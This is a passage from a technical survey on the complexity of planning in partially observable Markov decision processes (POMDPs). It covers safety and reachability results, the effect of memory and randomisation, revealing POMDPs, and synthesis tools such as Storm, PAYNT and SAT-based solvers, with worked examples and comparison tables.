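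### Exponential time and exponential memory

Every algorithm that decides almost-sure safety in POMDPs takes exponential time in the worst case. Any next state an opponent could choose also occurs by chance with positive probability, so an almost-surely safe strategy must be safe against every such choice. The problem is therefore equivalent to a two-player game in which one player sees only observations. Dietmar Berwanger and Laurent Doyen proved in 2008 that such games are EXPTIME-complete, and Chatterjee and colleagues extended the result to POMDPs.

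The hardness proof makes the agent simulate a computer whose tape has polynomial length. The tape has exponentially many possible contents, too many for a small model to represent in its states, so the state tracks only one cell, chosen at random at the start. The agent must announce the symbol under the tape head at every step, and a false announcement leads to a bad state if the head is on the tracked cell. Since the agent does not know which cell is tracked, it can be certain of safety only if it remembers the entire tape. The hidden clause in the reduction from 3-SAT works the same way. The agent makes some of the computer's choices, and visible coin tosses make the rest. If the computer rejects its input, the run ends in a bad state, and if it accepts, the simulation starts again. Deciding whether the agent can always avoid rejection is EXPTIME-complete.

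The hidden loops show that an almost surely safe controller may also need exponential memory. With loops of length 2 and 3, the agent has to count to 6. With ten loops whose lengths are the first ten primes, the model has 131 states, and the agent has to count to the product of those primes, 6,469,693,230. Randomisation does not reduce the memory needed. Every action that an almost surely safe randomised controller ever plays must be safe, so we can fix one such action for each node and observation and get a deterministic controller of the same size.

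In practice, the agent would never need to count that far. The system returns to the start with probability ½ at every step, so a controller that counts correctly to 1,000 and then presses buttons at random fails in fewer than one in $10^{300}$ rounds. This controller is not almost surely safe, but no real machine would run long enough for a failure to be likely.

A second model by the same authors, in which the agent has to reach a goal, does not allow this. The loops advance at every tick with no chance of a return, the agent observes nothing, and it has to press a button when its loop is in the last position. With ten loops, an agent that waits 2,310 ticks succeeds with probability 0.5, because 2,310 is divisible by five of the ten prime loop lengths. To reach 0.6 it has to wait 30,030 ticks, and to be certain of success it has to wait 6,469,693,230.

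Chatterjee and colleagues classify five kinds of requirement, each with probability 1 and with any probability above 0:

| Requirement | Probability above 0 | Probability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | NLOGSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Stay safe for ever | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Visit a goal infinitely often (Büchi) | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Visit bad states only finitely often (coBüchi) | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
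| Parity, a general form that includes all the others | undecidable | undecidable |

Reaching a goal with positive probability is the only easy case. It is in NLOGSPACE, a class inside P, because it only requires finding a path to the goal in a graph. An agent that chooses actions at random follows such a path with positive probability. In all the other decidable cases, exponential memory is both necessary and sufficient.

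For safety with positive probability, supports alone give the wrong answer. In the machine with a hidden bearing, which is sound or cracked with equal probability, the support after every day without a break is {sound, cracked}. A model that tracks only supports therefore has the same chance of a break every day, so in that model the machine eventually breaks with probability 1. The actual machine runs forever with probability ½. Chatterjee and colleagues instead look for a single state from which almost-sure safety is possible and which the agent can reach with positive probability without passing through a bad state. The agent then acts as if it were in that state. The crew, for example, assumes that the bearing is sound, which is true with probability ½.

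### Exactly one and arbitrarily close to one

If there are strategies that are safe with probability arbitrarily close to 1, then some strategy is safe with probability 1. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, prove the equivalent statement that if no strategy is safe with probability 1, there are a number of steps $n$ and a probability $\eta > 0$ such that every strategy fails within $n$ steps with probability at least $\eta$.

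If the support algorithm discards $\{s_0\}$ in round $i$, every strategy fails within $i$ steps with probability at least $p^i$, where $p$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. For 20 states and $p = 0.1$, this lower bound may be as small as $10^{-1{,}048{,}575}$. A controller that passes a safety check at probability 0.999999 is therefore no evidence that certain safety is possible.

Unlike safety, reachability can be limit-sure without being almost-sure. In the two-cell corridor, strategies can reach the goal with probability as close to 1 as desired (limit-sure), but not with probability exactly 1 (almost-sure). Almost-sure reachability is EXPTIME-complete, while limit-sure reachability is undecidable, so relaxing the requirement from almost-sure to limit-sure leaves no general algorithm.

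Reach-avoid requirements behave like plain reachability. If no action leads out of a bad state, reaching the goal implies that the agent has avoided all bad states.

### Strategies with one action per observation

Limiting the strategy's memory also makes these problems decidable, and most engineers want a small controller. It is enough to study memoryless strategies, because a strategy with $k$ memory nodes is equivalent to a memoryless strategy in a larger model. In that model, the state includes the current memory node, the agent observes the node, and each action also chooses the next one. The model grows by a factor that depends only on $k$.

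A deterministic memoryless strategy is a list with one action for each observation. A model checker can compute its probability of success in polynomial time, so the list is a short certificate and the threshold problem is in NP. Michael Littman proved in 1994 that the problem is NP-complete.

A reduction from 3-SAT shows why it is hard to find a memoryless strategy that succeeds with certainty. The environment picks a clause of the formula at random, and the agent sees the names of its three variables one at a time. The agent answers "true" or "false" to each name and reaches the goal if at least one answer satisfies the clause. It could always succeed if it saw the clause, but it sees only the variable names. Without memory, it must therefore give a variable the same value in every clause, so its strategy is a truth assignment and succeeds with certainty only if that assignment satisfies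 the whole formula.

If the agent may randomise but must reach the goal with probability 1, the problem is still NP-complete, as Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015) prove in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*. A memoryless strategy succeeds if and only if every state it can reach has a path to the goal, and such a path never needs more than $|S|$ steps. This depends on which actions the strategy plays under each observation, not on how often it plays them, so a list of allowed actions is a sufficient certificate. Without a limit on memory, the same problem is EXPTIME-complete.

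Limiting memory changes the complexity of limit-sure reachability even more, from undecidable to NP-complete, as Asadi and colleagues proved in a 2024 paper. A list of allowed actions is not enough here, because some actions must be rare. In the corridor, the robot should turn with a very small probability $\varepsilon$, but it never arrives if $\varepsilon$ is 0. The certificate therefore assigns a rank to each action, and the strategy plays an action of rank $k$ with probability proportional to $\varepsilon^k$. Forward has rank 0 and turn has rank 1. The low-ranked actions determine where the robot spends most of its time, and the higher-ranked ones determine how it leaves if it would otherwise stay there forever. Asadi and colleagues prove that if memoryless strategies can reach the goal limit-surely, some ranking of polynomial size certifies this, and that an algorithm can check a ranking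 in polynomial time. The result also holds for any fixed number of memory nodes.

### Random choices and sums of square roots

For a threshold such as 0.9, the exact probabilities in a randomised strategy matter again, and the best ones may be irrational. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, show that finding the best probabilities is NP-hard even for a blind agent without memory, which draws every action from the same distribution. The problem is easy if the agent must be deterministic, because it then repeats one action forever and a program can try every action.

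Their construction amounts to a robot that is locked in one of $n$ rooms, each equally likely, and cannot tell which. Key $i$ opens only room $i$, and every step in room $i$ costs $c_i$. At each step the robot tries key $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, so it takes $1/\pi_i$ steps on average to leave room $i$. Its expected cost is

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{c_i}{\pi_i} \;\ge\; \frac1n \Big( \sum_{i=1}^n \sqrt{c_i} \Big)^2 ,$$

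with equality if each $\pi_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{c_i}$. With two rooms that cost 1 and 4 per step, the robot does best if it tries the second key twice as often as the first. Its expected cost is then 4.5, compared with 5 if it tries both keys equally often. (The published proof discounts later costs, which complicates the formula but leaves the square roots in it.)

Deciding whether the robot can keep its expected cost to at most $d^2/n$ requires deciding whether $\sqrt{c_1} + \dots + \sqrt{c_n} \le d$. For whole numbers $c_i$ and $d$, this is the square-root-sum problem, or SQRT-SUM. The sum can be very close to $d$ without equaling it. For example, $\sqrt3 + \sqrt{20} + \sqrt{23}$ is 11.0000 to four decimal places, and only the fifth shows that it is greater than 11. A robot in three rooms with these costs can therefore get its expected cost down to 40.33347 but not to $121/3 \approx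 40.33333$.

A longer sum could agree with a whole number to many more digits, and nobody has proved that a polynomial number of digits is always enough to tell them apart. *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility* (2026) notes that such a proof would give a polynomial-time algorithm, since computers can calculate that many digits of a square root quickly. The problem has been open since 1976, and according to *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (2026), nobody has shown that it belongs to NP. Placing the planning problem in NP would therefore settle that question too. A strategy written out in full, the usual certificate, cannot be used here because the robot's best probabilities cannot be written as fractions.

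The proof of NP-hardness uses a different model. At each step the agent names a vertex of a graph, and it receives a penalty of 1 if that vertex is the same as the previous one or adjacent to it. The agent has no memory, so its choices are independent. It minimizes its average penalty by choosing uniformly from a largest set of vertices with no edges between them. By a 1965 theorem of Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus, the minimum is $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of that set, and finding $k$ is NP-hard.

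Vlassis and colleagues study discounted costs, but their results also apply to reach-avoid requirements. Discounting by a factor of 0.99 per step has the same effect as a one per cent chance of the run ending at each step. When a run ends this way, we can send it to a bad state with a probability proportional to the current cost, and to the goal otherwise.

They also show that the problem is in PSPACE. Later work determined its exact complexity. As Asadi and colleagues report, the reach-avoid threshold problem for randomised strategies with constant memory is complete for the existential theory of the reals, even if the strategies have no memory. Choosing the probabilities in a small controller is thus as hard as solving arbitrary systems of polynomial equations and inequalities. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (2026) has since improved the upper bound by placing the existential theory of the reals in the counting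 hierarchy, a family of classes inside PSPACE whose algorithms can query the number of solutions to an NP problem.

When the number of steps is fixed and a strategy may depend on the current observation and the time, some deterministic strategy is always among the best, and the problem is NP-complete. If one strategy has to do well in several models, for instance because the engineers do not know which is right, the best strategy may have to randomise, since a deterministic strategy that suits one model may fail in another. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem with several models is complete for the existential theory of the reals.

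### Randomising instead of remembering

Carr and colleagues compare randomisation and memory on a small POMDP that shows where the gain comes from. Three of its states, $s_3$, $s_4$ and $s_5$, all look blue to the agent. A third of all runs go to $s_5$, where "up" leads to the goal and "down" makes it unreachable. The other runs go to $s_3$ or $s_4$, where a wrong choice only delays the agent. But if the agent always goes up, half of the runs through $s_3$ and $s_4$ never reach the goal.

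An agent that always goes up therefore succeeds with probability $\frac13 + \frac13 = \frac23$, and no deterministic memoryless strategy does better. Suppose instead that it goes up with probability $p$ and down with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1. From $s_3$ and $s_4$ it now reaches the goal sooner or later with probability 1, because it eventually makes every necessary move. From $s_5$ it succeeds with probability $p$. Its total probability of success is

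$$\frac23 + \frac{p}{3} ,$$

which is 0.833 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.997 for $p = 0.99$. At $p = 1$ it drops back to $\frac23$, since the agent then never goes down. A strategy fitted to data could therefore lose a third of its successes by rounding a rare action down to zero.

The agent can eliminate the remaining risk with a little memory. The state before $s_5$ is yellow, unlike the states before $s_3$ and $s_4$. If the agent has just seen yellow, it goes up. Otherwise, it goes up if it has seen an even number of blue states and down if it has seen an odd number. This deterministic strategy reaches the goal with probability 1.

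Randomisation works well here because most mistakes are harmless. In $s_5$, where a single wrong move cannot be undone, it helps only to the extent that the agent rarely makes that move. In the hidden loops every wrong button is fatal, so choosing buttons at random cannot replace keeping count.

### Models that sometimes reveal their state

Another way to get an algorithm is to restrict the model instead of the strategy. In a revealing POMDP, each time the system enters a state, there is a positive probability that the agent receives a signal that identifies the state. The signals have to be random because if each state produced one fixed observation, a revealing POMDP would be an MDP.

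Suppose a beacon in the two-cell corridor signals the robot's cell with probability 0.05 at each step. The robot can go forward until the beacon signals cell 2, and then turn. This strategy reaches the charging station with probability 1, which was impossible without the beacon.

In *Revealing POMDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) prove that in every revealing model, if strategies can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1, some strategy reaches it with probability 1. They also show that an algorithm can approximate the best probability to any desired accuracy in exponential time. Their results extend to all parity requirements, for which Belly and colleagues had already shown that the almost-sure problem is EXPTIME-complete in these models. Each announcement removes the uncertainty accumulated in the belief, so one can calculate from the model a deadline long enough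 to get close to the best reachability value.

Bovy and colleagues prove that maximising reward over a fixed number of steps is still PSPACE-hard in revealing models. They take a hard POMDP in which the agent must avoid any loss, and show the agent the true state with probability ½ at each step. With positive probability the agent never sees the state during the run, so a strategy that avoids all losses must also solve the original problem. Reward maximisation is only NP-complete if the agent sees nothing between revelations. The agent can then plan a fixed sequence of actions for each state and time at which a revelation may occur, and these sequences together form a short certificate.

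For long-run average reward, Asadi and colleagues proved in September 2026 that approximating the best value in a revealing POMDP is EXPTIME-complete. In general POMDPs, no algorithm can approximate this value. To prove the upper bound, they find sets of belief supports in which the agent can remain forever, and show that the best average within each set does not depend on the starting belief. Whenever a signal reveals the state, the agent may commit to staying in such a set. They replace this commitment with a single action that reaches a goal with probability equal to the best average in that set, which turns the problem into reachability.

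The lower bound comes from almost-sure safety. The authors take any POMDP, make its bad states inescapable, and pay a reward of 1 for each step in a safe state and 0 for each step in a bad one. Each action in a safe state now has one of three outcomes, all with probability ⅓:

- The model moves as before, and the agent receives the usual observation.
- The model moves as before, and a signal reveals the new state.
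- The model returns to the initial state, and a signal announces the return.

If the original POMDP has an almost surely safe strategy, the agent can follow the same rule for belief supports here. A revelation only shrinks its support, and a return takes it back to a state from which it can stay safe, so its average reward is 1. If the original has no such strategy, every strategy fails within $n$ steps of a return with probability at least $\eta$, provided that the next $n-1$ moves are ordinary. The agent therefore fails in each block of $n$ steps with probability at least $\eta \cdot 3^{-n}$. Over repeated blocks, it eventually fails with probability 1, so its average reward is 0.

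An estimate of the average that is accurate to within 0.49 is enough to decide almost-sure safety. In this construction, the average reward is also the probability of staying safe forever. Computing even a very rough estimate of the best safety probability therefore takes exponential time in the worst case, although upper and lower bounds that converge to it exist for every POMDP.

It is unclear how many applications have this property. Asadi and colleagues give the example of sensors that report either an exact value or nothing. A sensor whose readings are always slightly noisy may never reveal the state. The machine with the hidden bearing is not a revealing model, because its crew can never learn that the bearing is sound.

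In the following table, "fixed" memory means a constant number of nodes, including none.

| Requirement | Memory allowed | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure safety | unlimited | EXPTIME-complete | Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009 |
| Safety with positive probability | unlimited | EXPTIME-complete | Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009 |
| Reach-avoid with probability 1 | unlimited | EXPTIME-complete | Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009 |
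| Reach-avoid with probability 1 | fixed | NP-complete | Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015 |
| Reach-avoid arbitrarily close to 1 | unlimited | undecidable | Asadi and colleagues, 2024 |
| Reach-avoid arbitrarily close to 1 | fixed | NP-complete | Asadi and colleagues, 2024 |
| Reach-avoid above a threshold | none, deterministic | NP-complete | Carr and colleagues, 2018 |
| Reach-avoid above a threshold | fixed, randomised | complete for the existential theory of the reals | Asadi and colleagues, 2024 |
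| Discounted cost below a limit | none, randomised | NP-hard, SQRT-SUM-hard, in PSPACE | Vlassis and colleagues, 2011 |
| Reward over a fixed number of steps, revealing model | unlimited | PSPACE-complete | Bovy and colleagues, 2026 |
| Approximate reach-avoid probability, revealing model | unlimited | in EXPTIME | Asadi and colleagues, 2025 |
| Approximate long-run average, revealing model | unlimited | EXPTIME-complete | Asadi and colleagues, 2026 |

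## Exact computation: searching for a safe strategy and checking a given one

No algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some strategy meets a given threshold, so the available tools solve narrower problems. Most of them search for one good strategy and compute how often it succeeds, which gives a lower bound on the best possible value. Some also compute an upper bound, or prove that no strategy of a limited kind meets the threshold. Each tool makes the problem finite by simplifying part of it, such as the set of beliefs or the strategy's memory.

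### Rounding beliefs to a grid

In 2017, Gethin Norman, David Parker and Xueyi Zou published PRISM-POMDP, which extends the widely used probabilistic model checker PRISM to models with hidden states. It replaces the infinite set of beliefs with a finite grid, for example all beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1. After most actions the updated belief lies between grid points, so the program estimates its value as a weighted average of the values at the surrounding points.

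This average is an upper bound on the true value. Suppose the goal is behind one of two doors and a bad state is behind the other. If the agent believes with probability $p$ that the goal is on the left, its best chance of success is $\max(p, 1-p)$, so the value at $p = \frac12$ is $\frac12$. On a grid in steps of $\frac13$, the neighbours of $\frac12$ are $\frac13$ and $\frac23$. Both have the value $\frac23$, so the estimate is $\frac23$. The average is never too low because averaging amounts to telling the agent which of the two grid beliefs is correct, and extra information cannot hurt it. For a lower bound, PRISM-POMDP extracts a strategy from the grid and computes its value in the original model.

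For $k$ states that look alike and steps of $1/M$, the grid has $\binom{M+k-1}{M}$ points, and this number quickly becomes too large. *Strategy Synthesis in POMDPs via Game-Based Abstractions* (Winterer, Junges and colleagues, 2017) tests PRISM-POMDP on a robot that crosses a room while a vacuum cleaner moves about at random. The robot sees three cells in every direction. When it stands in the corner of a 5×5 room, 9 cells are out of sight, and a grid in steps of 0.1 needs 43,758 points for this position alone. In a 6×6 room, 20 cells are out of sight, and the grid needs 20 million points. PRISM-POMDP took three minutes for the 5×5 room and 70 minutes for a 5×6 room. It ran out of memory on the 6×6 room, although that model has only 6,705 states.

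### Exploring beliefs and cutting off the rest

Storm, another model checker, starts from the initial belief and repeatedly generates successor beliefs. In *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*, Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022) stop this exploration at some point and assume that the agent follows a fixed, simple strategy from then on. If that strategy succeeds from state $s$ with probability $v(s)$, its value at a belief $b$ is $\sum_s b(s)\,v(s)$, so computing $v(s)$ once for each state is enough to evaluate every belief where exploration may stop. The explored part is then a finite MDP. Its optimal value is a lower bound on the POMDP's optimal value, because the agent could follow the strategy that achieves it.

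In the two-cell corridor, where the robot should turn only once it is in cell 2, the first three beliefs are (1, 0), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.01, 0.99). Suppose Storm stops exploring at the third belief and uses a fixed strategy from there. If that strategy is to turn at once, the third belief has value 0.99, and so does the whole model. If it is to go forward forever, the third belief has value 0, and the best remaining plan is to turn at the second belief, which gives 0.9. A good guess for the fixed strategy can therefore save a lot of exploration.

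Bork and colleagues also use belief clipping, which replaces a belief with a similar one that the program already has and counts the difference as a loss. For example, the belief (0.001, 0.999) is a mixture of (0, 1), certainty of being in cell 2, with weight 0.999, and (1, 0), certainty of being in cell 1, with weight 0.001. An agent that acts as if it were certainly in cell 2 succeeds with probability at least 0.999. The program can therefore replace this belief with (0, 1) and stop generating new beliefs. An optimisation program finds the replacement that loses the least probability.

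Bork and colleagues handled POMDPs with tens of thousands of states, and most of their lower bounds were within 10% of the corresponding upper bounds. The limiting factor is the number of explored beliefs, which can grow exponentially with exploration depth.

### Searching families of small controllers

PAYNT searches among finite-state controllers with a fixed number of memory nodes. In *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022) evaluate whole families of controllers at once instead of trying each one. A family leaves some entries in the controller's tables open, such as the action for a blue cell in the second node.

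PAYNT turns the family into a fully observable MDP in which the agent may fill an open entry differently in every state, even in states that look alike. No controller in the family can do better than the best strategy of this MDP. If that strategy misses the threshold, PAYNT discards the whole family after a single computation. If it meets the threshold and makes the same choice in all states that look alike, it is a controller in the family and the search has succeeded. Otherwise PAYNT splits the family and considers each part separately. In one small maze, for example, two cells look alike, but the best strategy goes right in one and left in the other. PAYNT then splits the family into the controllers that go right under this observation, those that go left, and the rest.

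The bound is weak at first and tightens as PAYNT fixes more entries. With every entry open, it equals the value of the underlying MDP for any number of nodes, because an agent that sees the state doesn't need memory. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with about 20 billion candidate three-node controllers. PAYNT found the best one after 105 model-checking queries and needed another 440 to prove that no other three-node controller is better, though a four-node controller might be. Since every extra node multiplies the number of candidates, PAYNT runs out of time when a model needs a lot of memory, unless only a few observations need it.

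Belief exploration and controller search have trouble with different models. In the example with 20 billion controllers, the agent can reach only nine beliefs, so Storm solves it easily. In another small model from the same paper, the best strategy always takes the same action and reaches its target in four steps on average. PAYNT finds it in less than a second. Storm would have to explore infinitely many beliefs, so it stops after 1,000. The strategy it returns takes 4.1 steps on average because it acts at random after the cut-off.

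SAYNT alternates between the two methods. It uses the controllers from PAYNT as the fixed strategies after Storm's cut-off, and Storm's strategies show PAYNT which observations need memory and which actions are worth trying first. With this help PAYNT found the best three-node controller after 23 queries instead of 105. Andriushchenko and colleagues also built a harder model, Lanes+, in which the agent has to reach a target in as few steps as possible. The tools had 15 minutes:

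| Method | Expected number of steps |
|---|---|
| Storm alone | 18,870 |
| PAYNT alone (two nodes) | 8,223 |
| Storm with PAYNT's controller after the cut-off | 6,471 |
| SAYNT | 4,805 (the optimum) |

PAYNT's controller was far from optimal, but it still reduced the result from Storm by almost two thirds.

### A game against an opponent

Winterer and colleagues make the problem fully observable by giving an opponent control over whatever the agent cannot see. They merge all states with the same observation into one. When the agent takes an action in a merged state, the opponent chooses which of the original states the agent was in, and the next state is then drawn at random. Both players see everything in this game, so standard algorithms can solve it.

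A strategy is $p$-safe if it reaches the goal without a collision with probability at least $p$. In the game, it must do so against every opponent. Winterer and colleagues prove that a $p$-safe strategy in the game is $p'$-safe in the POMDP for some $p' \ge p$. This holds because the real state is always one of the merged states, so the POMDP behaves like one of these opponents.

The guarantee is often too pessimistic because the opponent can do things that are impossible in the POMDP. Once a vacuum cleaner leaves the robot's view, the opponent can move it to any cell the robot cannot see. In a corridor four cells wide, the robot may therefore have to pass the same vacuum cleaner repeatedly, and the guaranteed probability of success falls from 0.923 for a length of 40 cells to 0.834 for 100 cells. If the robot remembers in which quarter of the corridor it last saw the vacuum cleaner, the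 guarantee is 0.973 at every length. Even without this memory, the strategies do better in the POMDP than their guarantees, succeeding with probability 0.996 in the 40-cell corridor and 0.998 in the 100-cell corridor.

The opponent also affects how the robot behaves. In a two-room model, the robot sometimes moves towards the vacuum cleaner to keep it in view, because in the game the vacuum cleaner moves at random only while the robot can see it.

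For rooms without obstacles, Winterer and colleagues computed these probabilities:

| Room | Guaranteed by the game | Same strategy in the POMDP | PRISM-POMDP | Underlying MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.9556 | 0.9556 | 0.9556 | 0.9556 |
| 5×5 | 0.9740 | 0.9825 | 0.9882 | 0.9882 |
| 6×6 | 0.9830 | 0.9933 | out of memory | 0.9970 |
| 10×10 | 0.9914 | 0.9999 | out of memory | 0.9999 |
| 30×30 | 0.9921 | out of memory | timed out | 0.9999 |

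In the 4×4 room the robot can see every cell, so all methods give the same result. In the 30×30 room the POMDP was too large to evaluate the strategy directly, but the theorem still guarantees 0.9921. The game is smaller because it does not store the vacuum cleaner's position when the robot cannot see it. For a room with $n \times n$ cells, the number of states grows with $n^2$ in the game and with $n^4$ in the POMDP. The largest room the game method solved within the 90-minute time limit was 50×50.

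The method relies on the agent always knowing its own position. In the two-cell corridor, the robot doesn't know its position, and the opponent can place it in cell 1 whenever the robot turns. The game then has value 0, although strategies in the POMDP come as close to 1 as desired. Remembering earlier observations does not help, because cell 1 always remains possible.

### Winning regions from SAT solvers

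If the agent must reach its goal with probability 1 and never enter a bad state, a program can work with belief supports, but there may be exponentially many of them. In 2015, Chatterjee and colleagues avoided listing them by writing the search for a memoryless strategy as a logical formula. Its variables represent which actions the strategy may play under each observation, which states it can reach, and from which states the goal is at most $j$ steps away. Its clauses rule out bad states and require a path to the goal from every state the strategy can reach.

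A SAT solver, a program that looks for a satisfying assignment, then either finds a strategy or proves that none exists. The proof holds for all memoryless strategies if the formula allows paths as long as the number of states. With 1,000 states, four actions and paths of up to 1,000 steps, the formula has about a million variables and, in the worst case, billions of clauses. Users therefore start with a low limit on path length. To find a strategy with memory, they must add memory nodes to the model, which makes the formula even larger.

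Junges, Jansen and Seshia removed the need to guess these limits in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*. Their program finds an easy strategy first and then builds on it. In their example maze, three dead-end passages lead south from a corridor. The middle passage ends at the goal, and the other two end in bad states. Halfway down, all three passages look the same. A robot that starts in one of the outer passages has to go north there and later south in the middle passage, which is impossible without memory. From the two ends of the corridor, however, a memoryless strategy reaches the goal. Once the program has found this strategy, it adds a shortcut that means "follow the known strategy from here". The robot in the outer passage then only has to go north and take the shortcut.

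Each round adds belief supports to a winning region, and an agent that stays inside the region can still reach the goal with probability 1. The program stops when it finds no more supports to add. Every region it returns is correct, but the program may miss some winning supports, so its failure to find a winning strategy does not prove that none exists.

The experiments used 12 models and a limit of 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory. The incremental method finished on all of them. One model, with 816 states and $7.7 \cdot 10^{25}$ belief supports, took 13,650 solver calls and about 12 minutes. A complete method, which represents all the supports in a compressed form, finished on only 3 of the 12. The older approach with a single formula was sensitive to its settings. On one model with a refuelling rover, raising the path limit from 15 to 30 steps increased the running time from under a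 second to 37 seconds.

*Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2018) describes a related solver that can take exact probabilities into account if the number of steps is limited. The solver first looks for a plan that works for one sequence of observations, then tries to extend it to all other observations that could occur. If this fails, it looks for a different plan. The requirement is stricter than a reach-avoid threshold, because the agent must become almost certain of having reached the goal under every sequence of observations. A plan therefore fails if the agent could observe that it has crashed, even if crashes are very rare. If the search fails, a longer plan may still exist, but each additional step adds more observation sequences for the solver to cover.

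### Constrained strategies and temporal logic

Engineers may also want a strategy that is easy to read, or one that works in several versions of a model. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) presents SMPMC, a program that combines a logic solver with the model checker Storm. The solver fixes the strategy's choices one at a time and respects any constraints on its form. After each choice, Storm leaves the remaining choices free and computes the best value still possible. If this value is below the threshold, the solver never tries that combination of choices again.

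In the paper's running example, a beetle on coloured tiles must move in the same direction on every tile of a given colour. Suppose the solver has picked north for yellow, south for red and west for blue, and Storm finds that the beetle cannot reach its target. With these choices the beetle never gets to a red tile, so the choice for red does not matter. The solver can therefore rule out every strategy that goes north on yellow and west on blue.

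Heck and colleagues compared SMPMC with PAYNT on 106 problems without extra constraints, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. SMPMC solved 88 and PAYNT 86, and each solved some that the other did not. On 112 problems that required a small decision tree that works in every version of a model, which PAYNT cannot handle, SMPMC solved 77 and a method using a single large formula solved 24. One solution is a five-node tree for a robot that must collect four rocks without knowing where they are. The robot slips to the left in one of ten moves, and the tree relies on these slips to send the robot in a spiral through the whole grid. The number of possible strategies remains the obstacle, although SMPMC can also finish by proving that no tree or controller of a given size is good enough.

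Requirements can also concern infinite runs, such as returning to a charging station again and again. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. Earlier planners rewarded the agent for being in any state from which an agent with full information could meet the requirement. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) shows that this can be too optimistic. In its example, two states look alike, and a fully informed agent could succeed from either. The action required in one state leads from the other into a trap, so an agent that cannot tell them apart has no safe choice.

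Zhou and colleagues instead look for winning supports, sets of possible states from which a single strategy meets the requirement with probability 1. The agent's reward is the probability that its belief assigns to such a set. This reward is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of meeting the requirement, because the agent can act from then on as if it were in the set. For the machine whose hidden bearing is either sound or cracked, the set that contains only "sound" is winning, so the guarantee is ½ on the first day and 1024/1025 after ten days without a break. A sampling planner steers the agent towards beliefs with a high reward, where the agent can switch to the guaranteed strategy. The planner uses samples to estimate the probability of reaching those beliefs, so this estimate is not a guarantee. Finding the winning supports can take exponential time, because their number can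 be exponential in the number of states.

A search that ends without finding a strategy means different things for different methods:

| Method | What an unsuccessful search proves | What exhausts time or memory |
|---|---|---|
| Belief grid (PRISM-POMDP) | no strategy meets the threshold, if the upper bound is below it | grid points |
| Belief exploration (Storm) | nothing, without a separate upper bound | explored beliefs |
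| Controller families (PAYNT, SMPMC) | no controller of this size meets the threshold | families or combinations left to examine |
| Game abstraction | nothing | states of the game |
| One SAT formula | no strategy with this much memory succeeds with probability 1, if the path limit is high enough | clauses in the formula |
| Growing winning region | nothing | solver calls |

### The product of a model and a controller

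Evaluating a given strategy takes much less work than finding one. A strategy is resolved if it fixes each of the agent's choices using observations alone, so that only chance remains in the model. Applying a resolved strategy to a POMDP gives the induced Markov chain, which a program can analyse without searching over strategies.

For a finite-state controller, the states of this chain are pairs $(s,n)$ of a model state and a memory node. In such a pair, the controller sees $O(s)$, takes the action $\gamma(n,O(s))$ and moves to the node $\delta(n,O(s))$. The transition probabilities are therefore

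$$P^F\big((s,n),(s',n')\big) = \begin{cases} P\big(s,\gamma(n,O(s)),s'\big) & \text{if } n' = \delta(n,O(s)),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the controller picks its actions at random, the first line becomes an average over the actions, weighted by their probabilities. The chain has at most $|N|$ times as many states as the POMDP, where $|N|$ is the number of nodes. It contains no beliefs, because the checker follows the true state, which the agent cannot see.

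In the two-cell corridor, the controller that goes forward three times and then turns has four nodes, so there are eight pairs of a cell and a node. We can work out the probability of success backwards from the last node:

| Node | Action | Success from cell 1 | Success from cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | turn | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | forward | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | forward | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | forward | 0.999 | 1 |

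Below the first row, each value in the cell 1 column is 0.1 times the value directly above it plus 0.9 times the cell 2 value from the row above. The robot starts in cell 1 and node 1, so it succeeds with probability 0.999.

### Linear equations for the probability of success

Most controllers can return to the same pair of state and node, and then we cannot simply work backwards. Instead we write an equation for each pair. Let $x_t$ be the probability of reaching the goal from pair $t$ without entering a bad state first. Then

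$$x_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \text{ is in the goal},\\ 0 & \text{if } t \text{ is bad or has no safe path to the goal},\\ \sum_{t'} P^F(t,t')\,x_{t'} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The program first searches the graph backwards from the goal to find the pairs that have no safe path to it. This step ensures that the equations have exactly one solution. Without it, a robot that stays in one place forever would give the equation $x = x$, which every number satisfies. For threshold safety, the program uses the same method to compute the probability of ever reaching a bad state, then subtracts it from 1.

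Gaussian elimination solves a system with $m$ unknowns in about $m^3$ arithmetic operations, and exact fractions need only polynomially many digits. The check therefore takes time polynomial in the sizes of the POMDP and the controller. For the 48 pairs in the grid world of Chakraborty and colleagues, the system takes about 110,000 operations to solve. However, a controller can be very large. In the model with ten hidden loops, the controller that counts to 6,469,693,230 would produce a chain with up to 850 billion states.

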